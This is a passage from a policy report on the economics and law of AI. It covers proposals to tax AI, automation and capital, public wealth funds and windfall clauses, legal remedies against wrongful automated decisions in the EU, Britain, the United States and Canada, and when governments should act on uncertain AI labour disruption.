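Lower payroll taxes would discourage employers from adopting AI that is barely cheaper than a person. But these taxes supply about 36% of federal revenue (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026, *The future of tax policy*), so abolishing them would make the loss of revenue much worse. Abolishing them could also weaken support for public pensions, which Americans see as earned through their contributions. Wenger recommends both raising demand for workers and finding revenue that does not depend on wages, which would require a second tax.

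Taxing work and capital at similar rates would also reduce one kind of tax avoidance. Some small-business owners now report part of their pay as profit to avoid payroll tax. If the rates were equal, they would gain nothing by doing so.

### Higher taxes on profits and capital

In Dynan and colleagues' scenario of permanent job losses, taxes take only about 15% of the extra income, because all of it goes to owners of capital. If the same people received it partly as wages, the average tax rate would be about 26%. Federal debt after thirty years would then be 94 percentage points of national income lower than without the extra growth, rather than 49 points lower. Gordon and Patel conclude that better taxation of capital income in general would help the budget more than a narrow tax on AI.

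A higher corporate tax rate would raise nothing for now from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which Ramzanali says make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Some of their suppliers are very profitable but pay far less than the official rate of 21%. Ramzanali cites effective rates of 1.4% for Amazon, 2.4% for Microsoft and 7.9% for Alphabet, Google's parent. Fast write-offs postpone some of the tax, so these companies may pay more once their investment slows. Even so, doubling the official rate would raise much less than the new rate suggests unless Congress also narrowed the deductions. Price and Suresh recommend stopping companies from moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries, where they can report the profits from it at a lower tax rate.

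Shareholders bear most of a corporate tax at first, but if companies respond by investing less, workers may eventually earn less. ITIF warns that discouraging investment at home could weaken the United States against China. Shareholders can avoid capital gains tax by holding their shares until they die, because American law does not tax their heirs on the earlier gains. Congress could end that rule without valuing anyone's wealth every year. A wealth tax would cover unsold shares, but wealthy people can leave a state that adopts one, and the courts might strike down a federal version.

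Taxes on *economic rents*, the returns above what an investor needs to go ahead, do less harm to investment. If an investor needs $8 a year from a project and gets $30, the rent is $22. A 50% tax on the rent takes $11 and leaves the investor with $19, so the project is still worthwhile. Oil companies still drill in Norway even though it taxes their profits at 78%. Norway lets them deduct most investment costs quickly, so it bears much of the cost when a well is dry.

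Korinek and Lockwood suggest that AI rents could come from monopolies or unique datasets. These rents would be harder to tax than oil rents, because companies can move AI assets, unlike oilfields, to low-tax countries such as Ireland, and officials may struggle to distinguish a rent from a reward for risky research. If competition drives AI prices down to cost, there may be little rent to tax, and most of the gains will go to customers.

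### Taxes on what people buy

A consumption tax applies to the gains from AI when people spend them. Korinek and Lockwood want it to replace much of the tax on labour because it does not penalise companies for investing. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, also favours a shift towards consumption taxes and considers it justified regardless of AI's effects.

Poorer people pay a larger share of their income in consumption tax because they spend more of what they earn. Suppose the tax is 20% of all spending. A worker who earns and spends $40,000 pays $8,000, or 20% of their income, while a shareholder who earns $1 million and spends $200,000 pays $40,000, or 4%. If the government also paid every adult $8,000 a year, the worker would pay nothing on net and the shareholder would pay $32,000. A government could also tax each person's income minus their savings, at higher rates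 for people who spend more.

A consumption tax is the most dependable replacement for lost revenue, but it does nothing to slow automation. It also does little to spread ownership, because the shareholder in the example can buy more shares with the other $800,000. *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood's technical paper, warns that very advanced AI could eventually erode the consumption tax base too. If AI companies put nearly all their income into data centres and power plants, people would consume little of it. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' growing stock of resources directly.

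### Taxes on AI use

AI companies bill many customers by the *token*, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens. They would charge only final consumers, as Korinek and Lockwood also recommend, because a tax on business purchases raises the price of everything made with AI. A law firm that replaced its junior staff with AI would therefore be exempt, while someone asking a chatbot for recipes would pay the tax.

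In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan proposes a token tax on the law firm instead. It would offset the payroll tax that companies avoid by using AI, and would start low and rise gradually. A company that trained a worker could earn a tax credit and use a third of it in each year that the worker stayed employed, even at another firm. Both proposals are called token taxes, but Irwin and colleagues mainly want to raise revenue, while Rajan mainly wants to protect jobs.

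The number of jobs Rajan's tax would protect depends on the price of AI. If $95,000 worth of tokens replaces an employee who costs $100,000, a 15% tax raises the AI's cost to $109,250 and the employee keeps the job. If the tokens cost $5,000, the tax adds only $750 and the AI is still much cheaper than the employee. The tax therefore mainly prevents "so-so" automation, which saves little. But it also raises the price of tools that help workers, such as software that suggests diagnoses to a nurse.

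AI providers could avoid a token tax by under-reporting their tokens, and other firms could avoid it by running freely available models on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the counts. If that failed, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model or, as a last resort, inspect the model itself. They admit that researchers have not yet worked out how to check the counts or set the standard amounts reliably. According to the description of Irwin's October 2026 seminar at INET Oxford, many technical, economic and legal questions also remain open.

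A tax on computing power would be easier to check, because data centres are hard to hide. But Korinek and Lockwood compare such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. The tax would also raise less money as AI came to need less computing power for the same work, even if the AI replaced just as many people.

In Congress, Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, according to Thomson Reuters. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the money would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The tax would raise less for these purposes the more job cuts it prevented.

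### Taxes on automation

An automation tax would apply only when a machine does work that people could do about as well. Acemoglu and colleagues found that if other taxes stayed as they were in the 2010s, the best rate would be about 10%. Employers would then automate a task only if that cut its cost by more than 10%, and employment would rise by about 1.1%. Unlike a general tax on capital, an automation tax would not make a hospital scanner more expensive, since no person could do the scanner's work.

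To tax AI that replaces workers, officials would need to know which tasks people could have done. A critic in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks, "What counts as one robot?" Taxing layoffs would be simpler, but a start-up that used AI from the beginning would pay nothing, and other employers might hire fewer people to avoid paying the tax later.

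Most economists who have calculated the best tax rate on robots have found that it is low. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. A robot tax props up the wages of older routine workers, who cannot change occupation. But a permanent tax would discourage young people, who can still choose an occupation, from learning the skills that robots complement. In an earlier version of the study, which the team described on VoxEU, the best rate was 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that.

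Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put the best tax on robots at 1 to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. Their paper *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* also shows that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

These results are good evidence against a high, permanent tax on industrial robots, but weaker evidence about AI, because AI may also learn to do the jobs that young people are supposed to move into. They also leave out the layoff trap, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's reason for taxing automation.

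### Public wealth funds

A government that taxes profits already receives part of what companies earn, but Dynan and colleagues give three reasons why owning shares could be different. First, Congress can cut a tax rate with a narrow majority, while selling a public fund would probably meet more resistance. Second, people may see dividends as their own income rather than as redistribution. Third, companies work hard to reduce their taxes so that more is left for shareholders, who would include the public.

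Alaska has put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund since the late 1970s, and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor halved the payment to save money, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. People could not safely rely on such a payment as their main income.

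Norway's fund spreads its risk by investing oil money in thousands of companies abroad. To protect the capital, the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value each year, and this money goes to public services rather than to citizens as cheques. A fund that owned only AI companies would do badly if the gains from AI went to their customers instead. It would also give the government a reason to protect those companies' profits when it should be regulating them.

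A wealth fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. At Norway's withdrawal rate of 3%, paying every American adult $1,000 a year would take a fund of $9 trillion. Paying $12,000 would take $108 trillion, more than three times annual US income. A fund that buys shares with borrowed money also exposes taxpayers to losses if prices fall. If it buys only publicly traded shares, it could miss much of the growth in AI. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

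### Public stakes in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a faster way to build a fund. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, from June 2026, would make leading AI companies pay a one-time tax of half their shares, according to the TaxProf Blog post *NY Times*. The idea came from two law professors, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), who argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

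A company with 100 shares could pay the tax by issuing another 100 to the fund. It would need no cash, so the tax would work even on companies that make no profit. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, because their stake would fall from 100% to 50%. The tax would not discourage future investment if everyone believed it would never be repeated, but investors who had just lost half of their stake might not believe that.

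Congress would also have to decide what counts as an AI company. OpenAI is an easy case, but Alphabet sells advertising as well as AI, and taking half of all its shares would tax much more than its AI business. If the law covered only companies above a certain size, some might split up to stay below it.

The US government has already taken a stake in the industry on a smaller scale. In August 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for government funding, most of which Intel was already due to receive as grants. Taxpayers could profit from the deal, but it paid no dividend to citizens.

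### What AI companies have offered

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues at Oxford proposed a voluntary alternative in which an AI company signs a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. In the paper's example, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion, so a company with $2 trillion in annual profit would give away about $171 billion.

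Signing would cost a company little today, because profits on that scale are unlikely. Korinek and Lockwood describe such clauses as insurance that requires no new tax. But a company that became so rich would have the means to escape its promise. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company instead.

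PYMNTS reports that OpenAI now suggests a public fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in 2021 that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares to a fund for all American adults. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI companies might pay 3% of their revenue to the government, acknowledging that this was against his economic interest. The tax would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI sales, which is less than 0.1% of what the federal government collects in a year.

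AI companies could benefit from moderate proposals, partly because these may head off harsher taxes. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Amodei has warned other billionaires that if they do not support a good version of progressive taxation, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". A small tax on every AI company would not put any of them at a disadvantage, and they could pass much of it on to customers. A public fund that bought their shares would also push up the share price. These benefits to the companies do not make the proposals wrong, but they are a reason to compare them with what a government could collect without the companies' consent.

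### Countries without AI companies

The tax a company pays on its profits depends on where it reports them, and an AI company can report them far from its customers. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals to discourage this. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from the tax's main cross-border rules, and most of the leading AI companies outside China are American. Companies can also choose where to build data centres, and American states compete for them with tax exemptions.

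Governments can instead tax sales to customers in their own country, as several do with digital services. The United States has threatened tariffs in response. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues think token taxes would meet the same resistance, and propose that countries adopt them together, because the United States would find it harder to punish a bloc as large as the European Union.

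Taxing AI where people use it would help a country such as Britain, where many firms may replace their own staff with American models. It would do much less for countries that sell office work abroad. Suppose an American bank closes a call centre in Manila and uses AI instead. The Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, but the bank uses the AI in the United States, so the token tax would go to the US government.

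The Philippines could buy shares in AI companies, as Norway's fund has done, and receive part of the profits no matter which country the companies report them in. But Norway paid for its shares with oil money, while a poorer country would have to borrow or cut other spending. The windfall clause was meant to benefit people worldwide. Unless companies sign it, though, countries like the Philippines would depend on aid from the governments that collect the tax.

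## What rules protect people from bad automated decisions?

Taxes and income support can replace lost money, but someone wrongly turned down by software needs other legal tools: notice that software was involved, reasons for the result, review by a person, an appeal to an outside body, and damages. Most laws offer only some of these, and several of the newest had not taken full effect by December 2026.

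Suppose Lena, a nurse in Leipzig, applies online for a €10,000 loan. A credit agency's software gives her a low score because it has wrongly matched her to another woman's unpaid debt. The bank's software rejects everyone below a certain score, so it rejects Lena within a minute.

### Europe's ban on fully automated decisions

If a bank's software turns Lena down, her best protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It bans decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even when the bank relies on a contract or consent, Lena can give her side, contest the refusal and ask for a person to step in.

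When a bank refuses a loan because of a credit score, the bank and the agency that produced the score might each say the other made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023, in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had turned someone down after a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would explain its method only in broad terms. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court looked for real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, rather than the formal right to make it.

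A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token human check. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's decisions to shut some drivers out of its app were automated, because the human review was little more than symbolic.

The GDPR also entitles Lena to meaningful information about how the software reached its result. The Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-information company. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. The explanation could, for example, show how different data would have changed the result. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must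 give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to pass on to the customer.

If the agency told Lena that she would have qualified without an unpaid debt of €2,300, she would spot the mistake at once. Saying only that it had considered her "payment history" would not help her find it.

She could then have the record corrected, ask the bank for a review, complain to the data protection authority and sue for damages. If she had meanwhile borrowed the money elsewhere for three years at 12% interest instead of 7%, the error would have cost her about €840. She would have to prove that loss, because the Court has ruled that a GDPR breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. Few people would go to court over €840, and the SCHUFA ruling alone came more than two years after a German court asked for it.

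Article 22 also does not cover decisions in which a person played a real part. If a loan officer weighed the faulty score against Lena's salary and savings, the ban would probably not apply, even if the score was the deciding factor.

The EU may soon loosen the ban. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to move away from it and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise from April that would keep the ban but widen the exception for contracts. A company could use the exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. That would help Lena's bank a lot, since a person can always assess a loan. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states agreed on their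 position on the wider reform in October 2026 but still had to wait for the European Parliament's position. Until the member states and the Parliament agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

### What the AI Act requires so far

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems rather than personal data. It treats software that scores borrowers, ranks job applicants or assesses benefit claims as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that overseers can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and to tell those affected that high-risk AI is in use.

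None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start that August, but a law called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, one reason was that the technical standards were late. The same law weakened a staff training duty that was already in force. Organisations used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff understood AI well enough. Now they need only help staff develop that understanding, without having to guarantee any particular level of it.

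Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, it applies even if a person made the final decision, so it would help Lena if a loan officer had signed the refusal. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, does not postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. The text does not clearly settle whether a bank owes an explanation before then. A bank could argue that it does not, and Lena's lawyer could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which includes credit scoring.

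Even when the AI Act applies in full, it will not guarantee that anyone looks at Lena's file. Article 14 makes oversight possible, but an overseer might satisfy it by watching a dashboard of approval rates without reading any applications.

### Britain, the United States and Canada

Britain has reversed the European rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows organisations to let software decide alone, under provisions that took effect in February 2026. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. If Lena lived in Britain, she would have much the same remedies after a refusal, but her bank would not need an exception before automating. The safeguards still do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, and ministers can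 issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law drops a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and a requirement to assess a system's impact (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It is due to apply to decisions from 1 January 2027, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

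If Lena lived in Denver, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* would allow the lender to notify her through a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of refusing her, the lender would have to describe the software's role in plain language and tell her how to correct false data. She could also ask for a review by a trained person who can overrule the software, looks at the underlying evidence and "does not default to the system output". The bill defines human review better than most laws do, but the lender would owe her the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it might argue that small loans do not earn enough to pay for one.

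Lena could not sue under the new Colorado law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take two fifths of one employee's time. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and a software supplier can be liable alongside the company that used its product. The Colorado law excludes fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a system like Michigan's MiDAS.

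Federal law already requires American lenders to give their main reasons for refusing a loan. Rejected job applicants have no such general right. California's privacy regulator finished rules in 2025 that would help some of them from 1 January 2027. Companies will have to tell people in advance that software will make the decision, and explain on request how it reached a result. They must also let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Employers don't have to offer either option for hiring if their tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

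California's rules apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Workday argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, and the rules would not cover an employer that could prove this. The rules also leave out government agencies, many small companies and most of the data in a bank-loan application.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments, so it could help someone applying for a visa but not for a bank loan. Before using a system, a department rates the system's possible harm on a four-level scale and publishes the result. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must also explain refusals and tell people how to challenge them. But the directive is a government policy rather than a statute, and it does not bind the provinces, which run most welfare programs.

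| | Applies in December 2026 | Covers decisions in which a person took a real part | Human review of a refusal | Right to damages in the law itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | No | On request | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Only in part | Yes | Not guaranteed | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | On request | Yes |
| Colorado | From January 2027 | Yes, if the software influenced the result | On request, if commercially reasonable | No |
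| California | From January 2027 | No | Sometimes, in place of an opt-out | No |
| Canada | Yes, for federal bodies | Yes | A person decides the highest-impact cases | No |

Most of these laws also leave it to the person to object. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 5% ask for a review, and reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see. Only 30 people would get their loan. If the same reviewers had to check every refusal, they would help 600 people but would also have to read all the correct refusals.

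### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software. He argues that most people cannot do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice and often override good advice. He also argues that promising human oversight can make it politically acceptable for a government to adopt a system that nobody would trust to run alone, and that when the system fails, its managers and suppliers can blame the employee who signed the decision.

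Blame for an automated system's mistake can fall on the person overseeing it. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had neglected the job, but Uber had assigned one person to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely required intervention.

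Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it starts. The public or its representatives would then review that evidence and approve or reject the plan. If caseworkers missed most of the errors in a trial, the agency could not defend the plan by pointing out that a caseworker signs every decision.

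Green's rule would delay good automated systems as well as bad ones. Caseworkers and judges never had to pass such a test, so a strict version of the rule could keep a poor human process in place while an agency gathered evidence about a better automated one.

Defenders of human review can also reply that catching a few errors may prevent most of the harm. Suppose software makes 100 errors. Ten are gross, such as mistaking one person for another, and cost each victim €20,000. The other 90 are subtle and cost €500 each. If reviewers catch nine of each kind, they miss 82 errors but prevent about three quarters of the total loss. People can also explain their case to a reviewer. Lena could say that she had never dealt with the company she supposedly owed money to, and a clerk could compare two dates of birth in a minute.

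That is a good reason to keep reviewers, but Green's objection about legitimacy still stands. An agency that expects its staff to catch only gross errors should say so, and should not use their presence to justify software that makes many subtle errors. The agency can also measure whether staff do catch the gross errors.

### Testing reviewers and software

Airports already test their baggage screeners with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A welfare office could test its reviewers in a similar way, by giving them invented files that contain wrongful refusals. The test would also need to include correct refusals, or reviewers could get a perfect score by overturning every refusal.

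If a reviewer caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 50 and 70%. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing the files with planted errors alone would take 33 hours, almost a full working week. Splitting the 100 files among 20 reviewers would take each of them less than two hours, but would measure the office's catch rate rather than any one person's. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of, and few officials would have planted an error about averaging incomes before Robodebt.

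Independent audits examine the software itself. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool influences hiring enough to be covered. The audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they would not have tested for the age bias that older applicants allege against Workday. Employers also pay the auditors, who might lose business by being strict. A public auditor would avoid that conflict, but taxpayers would have to fund it, and it would have to compete with AI companies for skilled staff.

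Reviewers also need to keep their skills, so an agency could have staff decide a random 5% of cases without AI. If it handled 100,000 cases a year and a manual decision cost £14 more, this would cost £70,000. The greater harm may be to applicants. If staff got 15% of cases wrong and the AI only 10%, about 250 more people a year would get a wrong decision. The agency could avoid most of that harm by running the AI on those cases afterwards and rechecking any where it disagreed with staff.

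### Decisions reserved for people

A legislature could go further and forbid AI to make certain decisions, such as sending someone to prison or taking a child from its parents. Nobody would then have to prove, case by case, that a particular system was unsafe. The harm done by a ban would depend on how much better than people AI becomes at these decisions. If a model could let courts jail fewer defendants without more of them missing trial, as simulations with New York data suggest, a ban would keep some people in jail needlessly. A ban would also achieve little if judges approved whatever the software proposed, so the law would need a test of who really decides, much as the Court of Justice needed one for credit scores.

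Similar questions arise when AI helps write the rules themselves. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for answers in American administrative law, which deals with a comparable problem. Congress hands power to agencies that know far more than it does and may not share its aims. It must give each agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Courts that cannot judge the science can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not ones invented afterwards. People affected by a proposed rule can comment before it takes effect.

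Caputo applies this to a developer that must decide when a new model is dangerous enough to need full testing. An AI could follow clear instructions to research and propose a threshold, giving its reasons, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. Caputo suggests that people might keep the most serious choices for themselves, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, or at least instruct and oversee the AI closely.

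The comparison has an important weakness, because the accountable person may end up approving nearly everything, which is the problem the procedure was meant to solve. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting how a model reasons could eventually reveal more than courts can learn about a human agency's motives. Until they do, a well-written justification is weak evidence of why an AI proposed something. Procedure also takes time. A developer that had to consult the public for a year about each threshold might replace the model before the consultation ended.

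### Can individual rights protect collective agency?

The rights Lena can use all concern the bank's refusal of her own loan. She could win, get the loan and be satisfied, even if the bank no longer employed any loan officers. Group lawsuits let people challenge a shared error together, as Robodebt's victims did. But these lawsuits still depend on someone having broken the law, so no one has a claim if every decision is accurate and every agency follows the rules.

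A country can still end up worse off even if every agency's decision to automate passes Green's test. For example, 40 public agencies might each have 1,000 caseworkers. Each agency shows that AI decides better than its staff, keeps 200 of them to review cases, and plans to borrow people from other agencies if its software fails. That plan is sensible if only one agency's software fails, because it would need 800 extra people, or about 20 from each of the others. But if ten agencies use the same supplier and its model fails, they need 8,000 extra people, and the other 30 agencies have only 6,000 between them. The government might then have to keep using software it knew was faulty.

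There would also be fewer officials who could refuse an improper order, which is one of the losses Kulveit and colleagues fear. An applicant cannot easily raise this in court, because the harm is not specific to that applicant.

Somebody therefore has to monitor the use of AI across the whole government. A parliament could require a yearly count of the decisions that AI makes or largely determines, the suppliers behind them, and the cases that staff could still handle without AI. Canada's published assessments and the Dutch Algorithm Register are a start, but a list of systems does not show how much the state depends on them. The parliament could also limit how many essential agencies rely on one supplier, and require each agency to run without its software for a few days a year.

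These measures would be expensive. An agency that kept 300 caseworkers instead of 200, at £50,000 each, would spend an extra £5 million a year. Forty such agencies would spend an extra £200 million a year on 4,000 people whom the government would not need on an ordinary day. A finance ministry looking for savings would probably cut these jobs first.

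## When should governments act if nobody knows how fast change will come?

A finance minister would want proof that the software might fail before paying 4,000 caseworkers to stand by, but that proof may come only after the caseworkers have gone. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a new technology but cannot tell what the technology will do. By the time its effects are clear, people depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive. Parson and colleagues add that the technology's spread creates groups with an interest in keeping it going.

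Collingridge saw a way out of the dilemma. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), he favoured rules that governments could adapt to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes another way out, which is to predict possible futures as early as possible. That is difficult with AI because forecasters' timelines differ by decades.

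Economists still cannot say how much of the fall in young people's employment AI has caused, so a government that acts now might tax or restrict the wrong thing. If it waits for a clear answer, firms will have reorganised around AI, and their owners will have more money to defend the new arrangement.

The obstacle to taking back delegated decisions is often practical. Suppose an agency replaces 800 caseworkers with software. Each year, it loses the chance to rehire a fifth of those still available, because they retire, settle elsewhere or fall too far behind on the rules. The agency can train only 100 new people a year. If a serious fault appears after one year, 640 caseworkers could return, and training the other 160 would take about 19 months. After five years, only about 260 could return, and replacing the rest would take more than five years. By then the agency would know much more about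 the software but be less able to act on that knowledge. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes the general point that a later, better-informed intervention may no longer work.

### Waiting, acting early and setting a trigger

The best argument for waiting is that predictions about particular jobs have often been wrong. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A government that had steered young doctors away from the field could have caused a shortage. The economist Liya Palagashvili also warned the US Senate in 2026 against treating the automation of tasks as job loss.

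Waiting is safe only if a government can act quickly once it has the evidence, and the United States struggled to do so during the pandemic. NELP reports that new weekly claims for unemployment benefits rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million, and that nearly every state's computer system crashed. In August 2020 President Trump announced a temporary supplement to benefits, but the money ran out on 5 September, when fewer than half the states had the program running. States also demanded repayment from people they had paid correctly, sometimes because federal officials clarified the rules months later.

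NELP still considers the emergency programmes a success, since they paid $850 billion to 53 million people. But it wants Congress to repair ordinary unemployment insurance before the next crisis, as bipartisan commissions recommended in 1980 and 1996. The Argument supports the same repair, though it doubts that anyone can predict whom AI will hurt. The strongest reason to act now is that the repair would be useful in any recession.

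Some measures also need to start early to work. Anthropic (2026) proposes giving every American an investment account. If $1,000 in an account grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $1,280 after five years and $2,650 after twenty. Anthropic accepts that such accounts would not protect people who lose their jobs soon.

The remaining strategy is to legislate now for measures that start automatically when an indicator passes a threshold. Lawmakers then need to agree on how to respond to an event, but not on how likely it is. Alex Bores, a Democratic congressional candidate in New York, has proposed an "AI dividend" that would pay Americans only if AI displaced workers on a meaningful scale. He compared it to fire insurance in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists the dividend's triggers, which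 include a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, and rapid growth in productivity without matching growth in jobs. Each trigger would need a precise definition before it could start payments.

Anthropic proposes the unemployment rate as the main trigger for government action. At about 5%, the government would prepare and set up the accounts. At about 10%, it would extend benefits and could regulate how fast firms displace workers. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, the government would replace lost incomes for much of the workforce and find new taxes to pay for it. The unemployment rate is easy to understand, but it can fall when people give up looking for work, as it did in November 2026. Anthropic therefore recommends watching wages, participation and the labour share too. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in when regulation begins,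 and a 10% threshold would delay limits on displacement until roughly 17 million Americans were unemployed.

### How a trigger can go wrong

A government might instead watch employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Suppose a law extends unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 52 for people who lose jobs in those occupations. The extension starts when employment there, averaged over three months, is at least 5% lower than a year earlier.

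Employment in these occupations holds steady at 10 million until January, then falls by 100,000 a month. The average for May to July is 9.5 million, so the fall reaches the threshold in July. Statisticians publish the July figure in September, and benefit offices need two months to change their systems, so the first extra payments go out in November. By then, someone who lost a job at the start of February and ran out of benefits in August has gone three months without them. A threshold of 2% would bring the first payments forward to August, but ordinary ups and downs in employment would reach it more often.

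The Sahm rule shows how a sensible trigger can give a false alarm. The economist Claudia Sahm designed it in 2019 to start government stimulus early in a recession. It signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over three months is at least half a percentage point above its low in the previous year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) notes that it caught all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. In July 2024 the increase reached 0.53 points, although output and employment were still growing. AEI's *Democrats’ Automatic Stimulus Proposals Undermine the Administration’s “Strongest Economy” Claims* (2024) pointed to several bills that would have started payments at once after such a reading.

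The harm from a false alarm depends on which policy it triggers. Extended unemployment benefits go only to people who are still out of work. If 200,000 of them drew $450 a week for ten extra weeks, the mistake would cost $900 million. Sending $1,000 to every American adult by mistake would cost about $270 billion, and wrongly stopping firms from automating could do lasting damage. A low threshold therefore makes sense for extending benefits, and a much higher one for universal payments or limits on AI.

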